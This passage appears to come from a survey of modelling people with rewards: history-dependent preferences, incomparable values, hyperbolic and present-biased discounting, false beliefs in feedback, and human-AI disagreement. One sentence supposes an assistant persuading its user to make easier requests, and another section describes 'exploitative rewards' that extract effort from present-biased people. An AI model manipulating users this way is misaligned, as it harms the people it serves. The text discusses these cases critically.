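| x | y | Yes | a + γd |
| y | x | Yes | b + γc |
| y | y | No | b + γd |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γc + γd, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. So no choice of the four rewards can make both acceptable policies have higher values than both unacceptable ones.

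Abel and colleagues also drew random lists of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Under nearly all the conditions they tried, some lists had no reward that fitted them, and such lists became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Ordinary wishes can also have no reward that fits them, but the experiment cannot show how often this happens, because random lists are not a sample of what people want.

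Suppose the father lets one child choose the bedtime story each night. He doesn't mind who starts, but he wants them to take turns. If the state is just "bedtime", the model has one reward for Asha choosing, a, and one for Ben, b. Over two nights, the fair orders are worth a + γb and b + γa. The unfair ones are worth a + γa and b + γb, which add up to the same total as the fair ones. If a is larger than b, the model predicts that Asha will choose every night. If a and b are equal, it predicts that the father won't care who chooses.

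### When adding history repairs it

The fix is to include who chose last night in the state. The reward can then be 1 for switching and 0 for repeating, which makes taking turns the best policy. Similarly, the state in the broken promise example needs to include whether a promise is outstanding. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet had it. The paper's algorithms learn what to remember by building a small automaton, a device with a limited number of memory settings that change as events occur. As *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) explains, the original state and the automaton's setting together satisfy the Markov property for such a task.

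If a person satisfies the first four axioms, what they want can always be written as a sum of rewards, as long as each reward can depend on the full history. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the utility of the history up to and including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. But this requires a record of everything that has happened, which is as impractical for rewards as for predictions.

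Pitis gives a rule for how much history the state can omit. Two histories can share a state if they end in the same situation and leave the person with the same preferences about what to do next. The father's thousand evenings then reduce to two states. If he wants the children to have had the same number of turns over the years, the state must include the difference between their totals. If he wants their totals to be equal every Sunday, it must also include the day of the week. In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) argue that fairness often depends on history in this way and often has to hold during a process as well as at the end.

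Including more history in the model doesn't help with the person who cares about a wallet she never finds, because no history contains the wallet. It also doesn't help with Sartre's student, who could remember everything and still have no preference. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives a smaller state from preferences over full histories, but it still takes as axioms that those preferences are complete and transitive.

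### The case against reducing people to preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that preferences adequately represent human values and that AI systems should therefore try to satisfy them. Someone could accept one of their premises without the rest.

One objection to using a reward is that some values cannot be compared. For example, a person might have to choose between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without considering them equally good. Experiments have found incomplete preferences like this in real people. A reward gives each option a number, so it must rank one above the other or treat them as equal.

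A traditional argument holds that rational people must have complete preferences, because others could exploit them if they didn't. Suppose a traveller cannot rank Lisbon against Barcelona but would like Lisbon better with free breakfast. She might swap Lisbon with breakfast for Barcelona, and then Barcelona for Lisbon without breakfast, leaving her worse off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that she can avoid this by never accepting something worse than an option she has already turned down. This seems right to many decision theorists, and it means an AI has no good reason to treat her missing preference as a mistake.

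Another premise is that people construct their preferences from reasons, which a reward leaves out. Two patients might prefer exercising at home to going to a clinic, one because the journey is long and the other because she hates exercising in front of strangers. The same reward could fit both, but a free taxi would change only the first patient's mind. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person judges the options by each value separately, weighs those judgements against each other where possible, and then chooses.

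They also hold that what people want depends on their roles and on social norms. A teacher may give her son extra help at home but refuse to favour him in class. A designer can describe her adequately by including her role in the state. But an AI that adds up reward across all her roles can raise the total by moving her into whichever role yields the most. For example, an assistant might persuade its user to make requests that are easier to satisfy.

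They conclude from this that an AI should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. This conclusion is about what an AI should aim for. A designer who only wants to predict whether a patient will exercise could reject it and still have to worry about the missing comparisons and reasons.

### A summary for a narrow task

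Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept the use of a single reward for some narrow tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or get help with maths homework, they are usually willing to trade quality against cost or time against comfort. The shoulder patient makes similar trade-offs among soreness, boredom and recovery every day. Her app can use a reward to summarise them without accounting for everything she values.

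In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a notation for a preference ordering. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two different sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. A designer who takes this view need only assume that the notation can express the preferences relevant to the task, not that the patient has a quantity of reward in her head.

Even in a narrow task, though, the options may not be comparable. Wang treats choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona as a hard choice with the same structure as the student's, but thinks it entirely appropriate to pick one arbitrarily. An AI that invents a preference there does little harm, so the low stakes seem to matter as much as the narrowness of the task.

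Wang also doubts that role-based standards escape the problem, since they too can leave options that nobody can rank. For instance, a good assistant should be honest and kind, but sometimes has to choose between the two. Wang proposes keeping several reward functions with slightly different weights and calling a choice hard when they rank the options differently. Suppose a month at a rehabilitation centre scores 10 for recovery and 0 for family life, a month at home scores the reverse, and reasonable weights on recovery run from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on family life. As the weight on recovery increases, the centre's total rises from 4 to 6 and home's falls from 6 to 4, so the ranking depends on the weights. It still does if the centre's recovery score rises to 11, as one would expect of a hard choice, but at 16 the centre ranks higher under every function.

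Wang has not tested this, and someone still has to choose the range of weights. The right range may also vary between situations. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) interprets separate rewards as separate moral reasons, and notes that a child's welfare may outweigh a promise in one situation but matter less than the promise in another.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that the comparisons used to align AI systems generally force people to choose, with no way to answer that the options are incomparable. The resulting data can hide this incomparability and make a perfectly rational person look irrational.

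*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) agrees that AI should not simply match preferences, but sees a deeper problem in preferences that are coherent but harmful. It also warns that negotiating standards with people who hold harmful values may end up endorsing those values. If that is right, there is reason not to serve some preferences, but a reward could still describe them accurately.

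For prediction, the greater risk is using a reward outside the task it came from. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. The reward in a shoulder-exercise app may predict exercise well on ordinary weekdays. If the company uses the same reward in an assistant that plans the patient's whole week, the assistant might book a session during the school play.

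## Discounting: how the model trades the present against the future

Constant discounting, the third of the six assumptions, does not fit the patient who puts off on Monday the session she planned on Sunday. Economists and psychologists describe people like her with other discount functions. A discount function, d(t), is the weight a person gives now to a reward t steps away.

### Three discount functions

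| Discount function | Weight on a reward t steps away | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | γ^t | A smaller γ means less patience |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / (1 + kt) | A larger k means less patience |
| β–δ, or quasi-hyperbolic | 1 if t = 0, and βδ^t after that | β below 1 is a bias towards the present; δ is long-run patience |

With γ = 0.5, a reward loses half its remaining value at every step of delay. With k = 1, it also loses half at the first step, but only a third of what remains at the second and a quarter at the third. Under β–δ discounting, the reward's weight takes an extra drop at the first step, then falls by the same proportion at each later step.

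These differences matter because they allow a person to change her mind merely because time has passed. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, give a common example. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Thirty days later, they would rather have $100 today than $110 tomorrow. This is a preference reversal. With some invented parameters, the three functions value the two payments like this:

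| | $100, seen 30 days ahead | $110 a day later, seen 31 days ahead | $100 today | $110 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.95 | 21.5 | **22.4** | 100 | **104.5** |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.2 | 14.3 | **15.3** | **100** | 91.7 |
| β–δ, β = 0.7 and δ = 0.99 | 51.8 | **56.4** | **100** | 76.2 |

The therapy patient's choice on Monday follows the same pattern. Suppose a session lowers her utility by 1 at the time and raises it by 1.2 later, with β = 0.7 and δ = 1. On Sunday both effects are in the future, so β discounts both. The session is worth 0.7 × (1.2 − 1) = 0.14, and she resolves to do it. On Monday the loss is immediate, so β discounts only the benefit. The session is now worth 0.7 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.16, and she skips it. She can then make the same resolution about Tuesday.

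### Why only exponential discounting keeps plans consistent

The two payments stay one day apart as they approach. Her choice depends on the ratio d(t + 1) / d(t), which is how much the extra day shrinks the later payment. For her never to change her mind, whatever the amounts, this ratio has to be the same for every t. If we call the ratio γ, then d(1) = γ, d(2) = γ², and in general d(t) = γ^t, which is exponential discounting.

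The economist Robert Strotz published this result in 1955. Lattimore and Hutter extended it to discount functions that change as the agent gets older. They proved that plans stay consistent only if the relative weights on future dates stay the same as time passes. If the weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only kind that meets this condition. A patient who cares equally about every day until a match on 1 June, and not at all about later days, would also be consistent, but her discounting depends on the date.

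Inconsistency can make an agent do very badly. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent gives equal weight to rewards at the present step and the next one, and no weight to later rewards. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. At every step it plans to collect the reward at the next step, so it waits for ever and gets nothing. An exponential discounter would eventually stop waiting and collect the reward.

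The Bellman equation needs the same constant ratio because it multiplies the whole value of the next state by a single γ. With k = 1, someone who has reached the next state gives weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3 to the rewards there and at the two steps after it. One step earlier, the same person gives those rewards weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which are the first weights multiplied by 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. Because these multipliers differ, the value of the next state no longer contains enough information to plan with.

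A designer who gives up exponential discounting also has to decide whether the modelled person foresees her own changes of mind. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) models naive people, who plan at every step as if they will stick to the plan. Lattimore and Hutter point out that someone who foresees these changes may pay to restrict her later choices, for example by booking a physiotherapist she can't cancel. She may instead make a plan that allows for what her later selves will choose. *Beyond the Bellman Recursion* (2026) uses this kind of plan as the correct answer when it tests a new method on an investment problem with hyperbolic discounting.

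### What people do

People everywhere seem to discount in some way. In *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) gave 13,629 people in 61 countries hypothetical choices, such as $500 now or $550 in a year, with the amounts adjusted to local incomes. They found discounting in every country, and 54% of participants showed at least one departure from the standard model, such as present bias. The most common departure, at 40%, was discounting gains more than losses, which none of the three functions can explain by itself because their weights depend only on delay.

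*A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies that estimated β and δ. It estimates β at 0.94 for money, so a payment loses about 6% of its value just by not being immediate. For non-monetary rewards, β is 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.64 to 0.86. Present bias about effort falls between the two, and effort is probably the closest match to a therapy session. An average like this may be a poor guess for any one patient, though. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021), which covered 220 estimates, also found present bias on average, but with large differences between studies.

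Some of the hyperbolic pattern in choices about money may have nothing to do with time. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value sums such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times by 4% each time, which is about $31. They would receive the money immediately, so impatience could not affect their answers. Participants still undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued sums that had shrunk many times, just as a hyperbolic discounter does with delays. Their apparent impatience declined 86% as fast as in matching questions about delayed payments. People who were confident in their answers about delayed payments discounted almost exponentially.

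Enke and colleagues conclude that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of the calculation, but not that present bias is an illusion. Experiments that delay both payments by the same amount and check whether people's preference reverses do not have this problem.

Someone who treats near and distant payments differently in a survey may still not change her mind when the distant date arrives. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, asked students to choose between a payment and a slightly larger one a week later, both for payments starting that day and for payments starting in about a month. When the month was up, he asked about the second pair again. More than half of the students made the same choice as before, but only three-quarters of these had treated the two pairs alike at the start, as an exponential discounter would. About half of the students who changed their minds had also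 treated the pairs alike. Present bias does not explain why these students changed their minds, but unexpected changes in how much cash they needed might.

However, experiments that leave the immediate consequence of a choice uncertain may underestimate present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide real tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when that consequence was certain. A preference reversal is also not necessarily a mistake, since *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* shows that an agent maximising its reward per unit of time would reverse its preferences too.

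There is good evidence that a constant discount factor misdescribes many people's choices, especially about things other than money, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

### Planning with the wrong discount function

An AI could still help people well even if it assumes the wrong discount function. Moore, Nofshin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions*, using simulated people who discount hyperbolically and an AI that plans as if they discount exponentially.

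Each simulated person moves through a small network of states until she reaches one of several end points. One is the goal, such as doing physical therapy, which has a reward of 1. The others are distractions, such as watching television, which have smaller rewards but may be closer. Like the shoulder app, the AI can make the person more patient for one step at a time.

Moore and colleagues compare an AI that assumes exponential discounting with one that knows how the person really discounts. The exponential AI misses an intervention if it does nothing when the better-informed AI would intervene. It makes an unnecessary one if it intervenes when the better-informed AI would not. Moore and colleagues consider a missed intervention worse, because the person fails to reach her goal, while an unnecessary one only annoys her.

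They prove that, under certain assumptions, an exponential model with

γ = 1 / (1 + k)

never misses an intervention. A hyperbolic curve is steepest at its first step, where the weight falls from 1 to 1/(1 + k), and every later step shrinks it by a smaller proportion. The exponential model applies that steepest fall to every step. It therefore never makes a distant goal look better, relative to a nearer distraction, than the goal looks to the person. Whenever she would give in, the model predicts that she will.

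Even if the AI predicts that she will give in, it might also predict that an intervention would be too weak to stop her. To rule this out, the proof has the AI assume that an intervention makes her perfectly patient. The proof also assumes that each action has only one possible result, that the steps along the way carry no penalty, and that the person always does what she values most. The AI needs the value of k, but it can set γ without information about how far away the goal or the distraction is.

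The proof is useful only if the model also avoids unnecessary interventions, because an AI that intervened at every step would never miss a necessary one either. Moore and colleagues show that a larger γ makes unnecessary interventions less likely, and 1/(1 + k) is the largest value that is safe at every distance.

Economists have an older way to choose γ. Suppose that a reward might disappear while the person waits for it, and call the rate at which this happens the hazard rate. If she knows the hazard rate is λ, she should discount exponentially with γ = exp(−λ). If she is unsure of it, and her uncertainty follows an exponential distribution with mean k, averaging over the possibilities gives exactly 1/(1 + kt). The older method replaces the uncertain rate with its mean, which gives

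γ = exp(−k)

This is always smaller than 1/(1 + k). It never misses an intervention under the same assumptions, but it leads to more unnecessary ones.

For example, suppose k = 1, the goal is at a path length of 3, and a distraction is at a path length of 1. The model discounts an end point by its path length minus 1, so the distraction keeps its full value and the goal is discounted by two steps. To the person, the goal is worth 1/(1 + 2) ≈ 0.33 of its full value. The exponential model gives 0.5² = 0.25 with γ = 1/(1 + k) = 0.5, and about 0.14 with γ = exp(−1) ≈ 0.37.

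| Value of the distraction | What the person does | Prediction with γ = 1/(1 + k) | Prediction with γ = exp(−k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Gives in | Gives in | Gives in |
| 0.3 | Reaches the goal | Gives in | Gives in |
| 0.2 | Reaches the goal | Reaches the goal | Gives in |

At 0.4 she needs help, and all the models predict this. At 0.3 both exponential models would make the AI intervene when she would have managed alone. At 0.2 only exp(−k) makes that mistake. If the AI had both path lengths, it could use a γ of 0.58, which gives the goal a value of 0.33 and predicts all three cases correctly, but a real app often won't have them.

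### Why the wrong model gave better help

Moore and colleagues then dropped several of these assumptions. They generated 1,000 random environments with 8 to 20 states, two actions, one goal and one distraction worth between 0.1 and 0.5. Each step towards an end point now carried a negative reward. The simulated people had values of k between 0.1 and 5, and usually took the action they valued most. The AI gained 1 when a person reached the goal, lost 1 when she reached the distraction, and lost a small amount for each intervention.

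The AI had 100 episodes to learn where each action led. Every episode began in a state where the best policy was to intervene. The researchers ran each environment five times.

One version of the AI modelled the person as a hyperbolic discounter, using her true k and the true strength of the interventions. It approximated hyperbolic values by averaging over 500 exponential ones. It predicted how people valued their options more accurately than the exponential versions did, but it earned less reward than the AI with γ = 1/(1 + k) because it missed more interventions. When the researchers gave it the true transitions, it did as well as an AI with complete information, so the lower reward came from combining an accurate model of the person with an inaccurate model of her surroundings.

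For example, suppose again that k = 1, and that a distraction worth 0.3 is at a path length of 1. The goal is at a path length of 4, so it is worth 0.25 to the person and she will give in. Early on, the AI may estimate the goal's path length as 3. Using the hyperbolic model, it would then value the goal at 0.33, predict that she will persist, and do nothing. Using the exponential model with γ = 0.5, it would value the goal at 0.25, correctly predict that she will give in, and intervene. The exponential prediction is correct because the AI underestimates both the distance and her patience, and the two errors cancel out.

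When the AI overestimates the distance instead, the exponential model makes unnecessary interventions more likely. In the experiment, these carry a small penalty, whereas letting someone reach the distraction rather than the goal carries a penalty of 2. A model that is too pessimistic about people therefore makes the worse mistake less likely.

An AI can be too pessimistic. One that always intervened made unnecessary interventions at a rate of about 0.8, compared with 0.075 for the AI with γ = exp(−k), and earned a low reward. The AI with γ = 1/(1 + k) made even fewer unnecessary interventions than the exp(−k) AI, and did better than it except with people who were already patient. It also did better than an AI that tried to learn γ from behaviour, especially in early episodes, though this advantage shrank as the goal got further away. The main results held when actions had uncertain effects.

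The shape of the discount function may not explain the whole difference in the experiment. The AIs with a fixed γ also assumed that interventions worked perfectly, while the hyperbolic AI used their true strength, which alone would make it less likely to intervene. Pessimism also becomes less attractive if people tire of messages, as the habituation models assume, because an unnecessary message then does more harm than a moment's annoyance.

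Moore and colleagues used only simulated people and left out preference reversal, so these people undervalue distant goals but don't make a plan on Sunday and abandon it on Monday. The hyperbolic AI's averaging method comes from earlier work, which *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) similarly criticises for overlooking the need for policies that change with time. Moore and colleagues say it is unclear whether an AI with an exponential model could plan interventions that help people commit in advance.

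A real app would also need an estimate of k, which Moore and colleagues suggest getting from an existing questionnaire about money. Given what Enke and colleagues found, the answers might partly measure how well the patient does arithmetic. People also seem to be less biased towards the present with money than with other rewards.

### Giving up midway

Preference reversal is central to the model in *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026). A person has a fixed number of steps to reach a target, such as 30 hours of exercise in a month, and gets a reward only if she reaches it. Doing an amount x in one step takes x^α effort, where α is greater than 1, so cramming is harder than spreading the work out. At each step she makes the best plan according to her β–δ weights and expects to stick to it, but she carries out only the first part before planning again.

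In an invented two-week version with α = 2, β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the target is 6 hours and the reward, worth 30, arrives in the third week. In the first week her best plan is to do 2 hours now and 4 next week. The cost is 2² + 0.5 × 4² = 12 and the reward is worth 0.5 × 30 = 15, so she starts. In the second week the remaining 4 hours cost 4² = 16, because they are no longer discounted. The reward is still worth 15, so she quits and gets nothing for the 2 hours of exercise she has done.

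An exponential discounter would never do this. Akagi and Kurashima show that with β = 1, a person either never starts or finishes, whatever the value of δ. With a smaller β it depends on both numbers. In the two-week version, there are some targets and rewards that would make her quit midway if

β(1 + βδ) < 1

This means a β below 0.62 when δ = 1, and below 0.73 when δ = 0.5. Someone with a β of 0.7 would therefore never quit midway if she had perfect long-run patience (δ = 1), but might if she had little (δ = 0.5). Longer tasks have no simple formula for the threshold, but Akagi and Kurashima prove that a threshold exists for every δ, and their calculations show that it rises as δ falls. It also rises when cramming is easier, because putting the work off looks more attractive.

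Much of the earlier research, including Kleinberg and Oren's, set δ to 1 to focus on β. In such a model, a reward in 5 days is worth the same as one in 365 days.

### Rewards the person never receives

Akagi and Kurashima next ask which target a designer should set to get the most progress for a given reward. Sometimes that target is one the person will never reach. She believes she will reach it and works towards it, then gives up, and the designer gets her progress without giving the reward. Akagi and Kurashima call this an exploitative reward.

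Suppose a task lasts 100 days, a day's cost is the square of the hours worked that day, the reward is 100, β is 0.2 and δ is 1. According to their formulas, the highest target the person will reach is about 12 hours. If the designer announces a target of 45 hours, the person works about 19 hours and quits with a week to go.

A β of 0.2 is much lower than average estimates for people. With β = 0.5 the same trick gains only about 5%, and with β = 0.75 it gains nothing. The trick also needs a large δ, because a person with little long-run patience won't work towards a distant reward.

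Akagi and Kurashima raise three ethical concerns. Repeated failure may damage people's confidence in their own abilities. People may stop trusting whoever set the target and become less willing to make an effort. And the method works best on people with a strong present bias, who may therefore bear much larger losses than everyone else. The loss of trust would also make the model's predictions wrong, because the simulated person believes in every new target no matter how many she has missed.

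A designer can rule out such rewards by allowing only those that lead the person to reach the target. Under that restriction, Akagi and Kurashima also work out how to split one large reward into smaller ones for shorter periods. For a given β, the periods should be shorter when δ is smaller. Field studies put β at roughly 0.5 to 0.9 and δ at 0.90 to 0.99, and in that range the best schedule is very sensitive to δ.

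The case for unobtainable rewards may depend on the choice of discount function. In a related model with continuous time and hyperbolic discounting, such rewards never increase progress, and splitting the reward finely is always best. Akagi and Kurashima do not know exactly why the two models give different results, but suggest the shape of the discount function may be the reason. They call for experiments to test which model better describes real people. Until then, a designer who misleads people for their own good would be relying on an effect that real people may not show.

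## What the person believes about the world and about the AI

The fourth assumption is that the person's beliefs are correct. In a human MDP, the transition probabilities T determine what happens when the patient exercises. Most models assume she solves the Bellman equation with the same T, so T also determines what she expects to happen.

A designer can drop this assumption by giving the patient her own transition probabilities, T_H. She plans with T_H, but the actual outcomes follow T, so her choices can make sense given her beliefs and still turn out badly.

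### A sensible choice that looks like a strange preference

Take the earlier example of a patient one place short of recovery, who exercises because a session costs her only 1 and works half the time, recovery is worth 10, and γ is 0.9. Now suppose a friend did the same exercises for months without success, and she believes that a session works one time in twenty. To her, a session is worth

−1 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 10 = −0.55

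so she skips it.

An app that assumes she knows the true odds has to attribute the skipping to how little she values recovery. If R is the value of recovery, skipping makes sense only when −1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × R is below 0, so R must be below about 2.2. The app concludes that a working shoulder is worth no more to her than about two days of exercise.

That conclusion leads to wrong predictions elsewhere. Suppose a surgeon offers her an operation that is certain to work but causes pain with a reward of −5. She would accept, because −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. The app would calculate the operation's value as about −3 and predict that she will refuse.

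It also leads to the wrong kind of help. Making the sessions more pleasant would get her exercising only if the app cut their burden by more than half, but convincing her that a session works more than one time in nine would be enough by itself.

### Inferring beliefs from play

An app cannot determine which explanation is right from her skips alone. An early attempt at the problem, *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018), studied people doing tasks whose rewards were already known. Its method assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann choice rule but plans with T_H. It then searches for the T_H that makes the recorded actions most probable. An AI can use the beliefs represented by that T_H to infer what the person wants in a new task.

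Observing a player on one known task is not enough to work out what they believe the buttons do. If the player is always heading for the same square, a belief that every button leads there would explain any move. With several targets, a single set of beliefs has to explain the moves towards all of them.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated players who were wrong about which button did what. The estimates of the players' beliefs became more accurate as the number of targets rose. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the players knew what the buttons did, inferred the wrong rewards, but it inferred accurate ones when given the estimated beliefs.

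They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. People crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The physics of a slower version of the game best explained their play. To help a player, the program worked out where the chosen action would have taken the craft in the slower game, then took the action that came closest to that result in the real game. Players landed successfully far more often with this help. Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

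The estimated beliefs were useful, but the players may not have held them. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might benefit anyone with ordinary reflexes, whatever they believed about the physics. Reddy and colleagues also point out that a player could know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real physics is too hard to calculate.

### False beliefs and feedback

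AI systems often learn what people want from their feedback on the AI's behaviour. The usual methods assume that the person giving the feedback knows T. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students, that tested whether beliefs about T change the feedback.

Participants helped an elf plan routes to a cookie across a grid with many holes. The researchers randomly assigned them to maps that showed either dry grass or ice. Some participants read that the ground was stable, and others read that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal. Participants never saw the elf walk, so they could not revise their beliefs by watching it.

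To work out the best routes, the researchers gave each step a reward of −1 and falling into a hole a reward of −100. On slippery ground, the elf had a one-in-three chance of slipping when it was next to a hole. A step along the edge therefore carries an average extra penalty of about 33 on slippery ground and none on stable ground. Someone who believes the ground is slippery should accept a long detour. An AI that knows the ground is stable might conclude from the detour that the person likes long walks.

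Participants rated how likely the elf was to slip on a route along the edge. They then gave feedback by choosing between two routes, dragging parts of a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that made the elf stop and replan. The researchers measured whether the resulting routes were closer to the best ones for slippery or stable ground.

Telling people that the ground was stable moved their feedback by about one standard deviation towards the stable-ground routes. In the statistical analysis, the change in how dangerous they rated the edge accounted for 0.59 standard deviations of this shift with the grass maps and 0.33 with the ice maps. The pattern did not differ significantly between the three kinds of feedback, so replacing comparisons with corrections would probably not solve the problem.

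Because the instructions were assigned at random, the trial is strong evidence that they caused the change in feedback. How much of the change came from beliefs is less certain, since the researchers could not randomise the danger ratings. Some participants may have treated the text as a hint about which routes to choose, although it only described the ground. The two descriptions were also extreme opposites, so the trial cannot show how much everyday misconceptions distort feedback.

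In real use, people could learn from watching the AI act. But Shaheen and colleagues note that a cautious user may stop the AI before it tries the action that would prove her wrong. The patient who never exercises has the same problem, because she never sees that a session helps.

### A user who forgets

People can also understand how the world works but be wrong about its current state. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes how a robot can watch someone at home, infer what they believe about their surroundings, and choose which objects to tell them about. Its experiment assumed the person had perfect perception.

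Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people with imperfect memory. Someone who has lost a phone may search the wrong rooms for a good reason, having forgotten where they last used it. The model has three parts:

- Memory: h̃_t ~ f_θ(h̃_{t−1}, o_t, a_{t−1})
- Belief: b̃_t(s) = P(s | h̃_t)
- Choice: P(a | b̃_t) ∝ exp(τ × Q(b̃_t, a; θ))

Here h̃ is what the person remembers, o is what they have just seen, and a is an action. The function f_θ randomly removes or alters memories, and θ sets how forgetful the person is. The belief b̃ assigns a probability to each possible state. Q is the value of an action to someone with that belief and memory, and τ sets how reliably the person picks the best action.

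Because a person may have lost an old memory since yesterday, the model recalculates their belief from everything they still remember. A person with perfect memory could instead update yesterday's belief using today's observation.

Zhu and colleagues simulated players in a small maze. An object in a room at the bottom shows which of two exits at the top is correct. At every step, the player loses each memory of seeing the object with probability θ. If θ is 0.4, the memory of one sighting has a 0.6³ ≈ 0.22 chance of lasting three steps. If the player also saw the object on each of the two steps before that sighting, the chance that at least one memory remains is about 0.37.

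The simulated players adapted to their forgetfulness. With θ at 0, they looked once and went to the right exit. At 0.4 they stayed to look several times, and at 0.7 they went back to check when they had forgotten. At 1 they guessed without looking. An observer who assumed perfect memory might conclude that some players enjoyed looking at the object and others did not care which exit they reached.

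To infer θ, the AI keeps a list of possible values and a set of simulated memories for each one. After every action by the player, it does the following:

1. It applies one round of forgetting to each simulated memory.
2. It works out what a player with that memory would believe, and how likely that player would be to take the action the AI has just seen.
3. It gives more weight to the values of θ that made the action likely.

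This method is called nested particle filtering. If a player turns back to look again, for instance, a θ of 0 loses most of its weight. In simulations, the average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90% within 45 steps.

The researchers also trained an assistant that could remind the player of what they had seen or suggest a move, which carried a larger penalty. It rarely offered help to players with good memories, gave more reminders to moderately forgetful ones, and suggested moves to those who would forget a reminder immediately.

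These results show that the method works when its assumptions are true. The simulated players forgot in exactly the way the AI assumed, and the players and the AI both knew the true transition probabilities. Zhu and colleagues say that their memory model is probably too simple for realistic agents, and they have not tested it on people.

### When the person and the AI disagree about the world

If the person can overrule the AI, her false beliefs affect what the AI should do. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) models a person and an AI that have the same reward but assume different transition probabilities. The AI, whose probabilities are correct, commits to a policy, and the person responds with whatever seems best according to her own probabilities.

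One of their examples is a self-driving car whose driver overestimates the risk of an accident. She can override the car, but doing so takes effort. In an invented version of this example, she loses 100 points for an accident and 1 point for an override, and she thinks accidents are 25 times as likely as they are. The fast lane saves time worth 5 points and has a 0.3% risk of an accident. The middle lane saves time worth 2 points and has a 0.1% risk. The slow lane saves no time and has no risk.

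| Car's choice | True value | Value to the driver | Her response | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast lane | 4.7 | −2.5 | Moves to the slow lane | −1 |
| Middle lane | 1.9 | −0.5 | Lets it continue | 1.9 |
| Slow lane | 0 | 0 | Lets it continue | 0 |

A car that assumes she shares its beliefs picks the fast lane and gets the worst result. It would do better to adopt her mistaken beliefs and take the slow lane. The best choice is the middle lane, which she doesn't dislike enough to override.

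In simulations of a highway and of a game about finding food and maintaining shelter, AIs that knew the person's beliefs did considerably better than one that assumed the person was right about the world. When the penalty for overriding was small, the AI that made this assumption also did worse than one that adopted the person's errors, as in the table.

Longer tasks are harder to solve because the driver's current action depends on what the car has committed to do later. The current state is not enough to predict her response, so the Bellman equation does not hold. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use an approximate method that works backwards from the last step.

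They assume that the AI already knows the driver's beliefs and how much she dislikes overriding. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, have the AI infer both from her overrides. Their simulated person overrides an action if

(value of her preferred action) − (value of the AI's action) > (cost of overriding)

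with both values calculated from her own beliefs. She also has an optimistic belief about the AI, which is that it will do what she would do from the next step onwards.

In the food and shelter game, their AI took about 10 of the 100 steps to work out the person's beliefs, and it did better than either the naive AI or the person alone. When the researchers made the person right and the AI wrong, the AI learned a better policy from being overridden.

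Çelikok and colleagues identify a further difficulty when neither side can see the whole state. Suppose a person and an AI control a rover that uses a sensor to look for valuable rocks, and the person wrongly thinks the sensor is poor. Both see the same readings but form different beliefs about the rocks, so they may disagree about where to go even if they want the same thing. The AI may have to bring their beliefs closer together before the person will accept its choices, and the drawbacks of doing so can outweigh the benefits.

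### Guessing what the AI wants

A person working with an AI also forms beliefs about what it is trying to do. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fire that a person and an AI can put out only with both a hydrant and an extinguisher. The person is closer to the hydrant. If the AI assumes she will go to the nearest tool whatever it does, it makes a long trip for the extinguisher, and the job takes 12 steps. If the AI heads for the hydrant and she understands why, she fetches the extinguisher, and the job takes 9 steps.

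Yu and colleagues model two kinds of people. A level-0 person pursues a goal without considering her partner. A level-1 person assumes that her partner is level-0 and uses Bayes' rule to infer its goal from its moves. People watching the animated dots in Baker and colleagues' experiment seemed to infer goals in much the same way.

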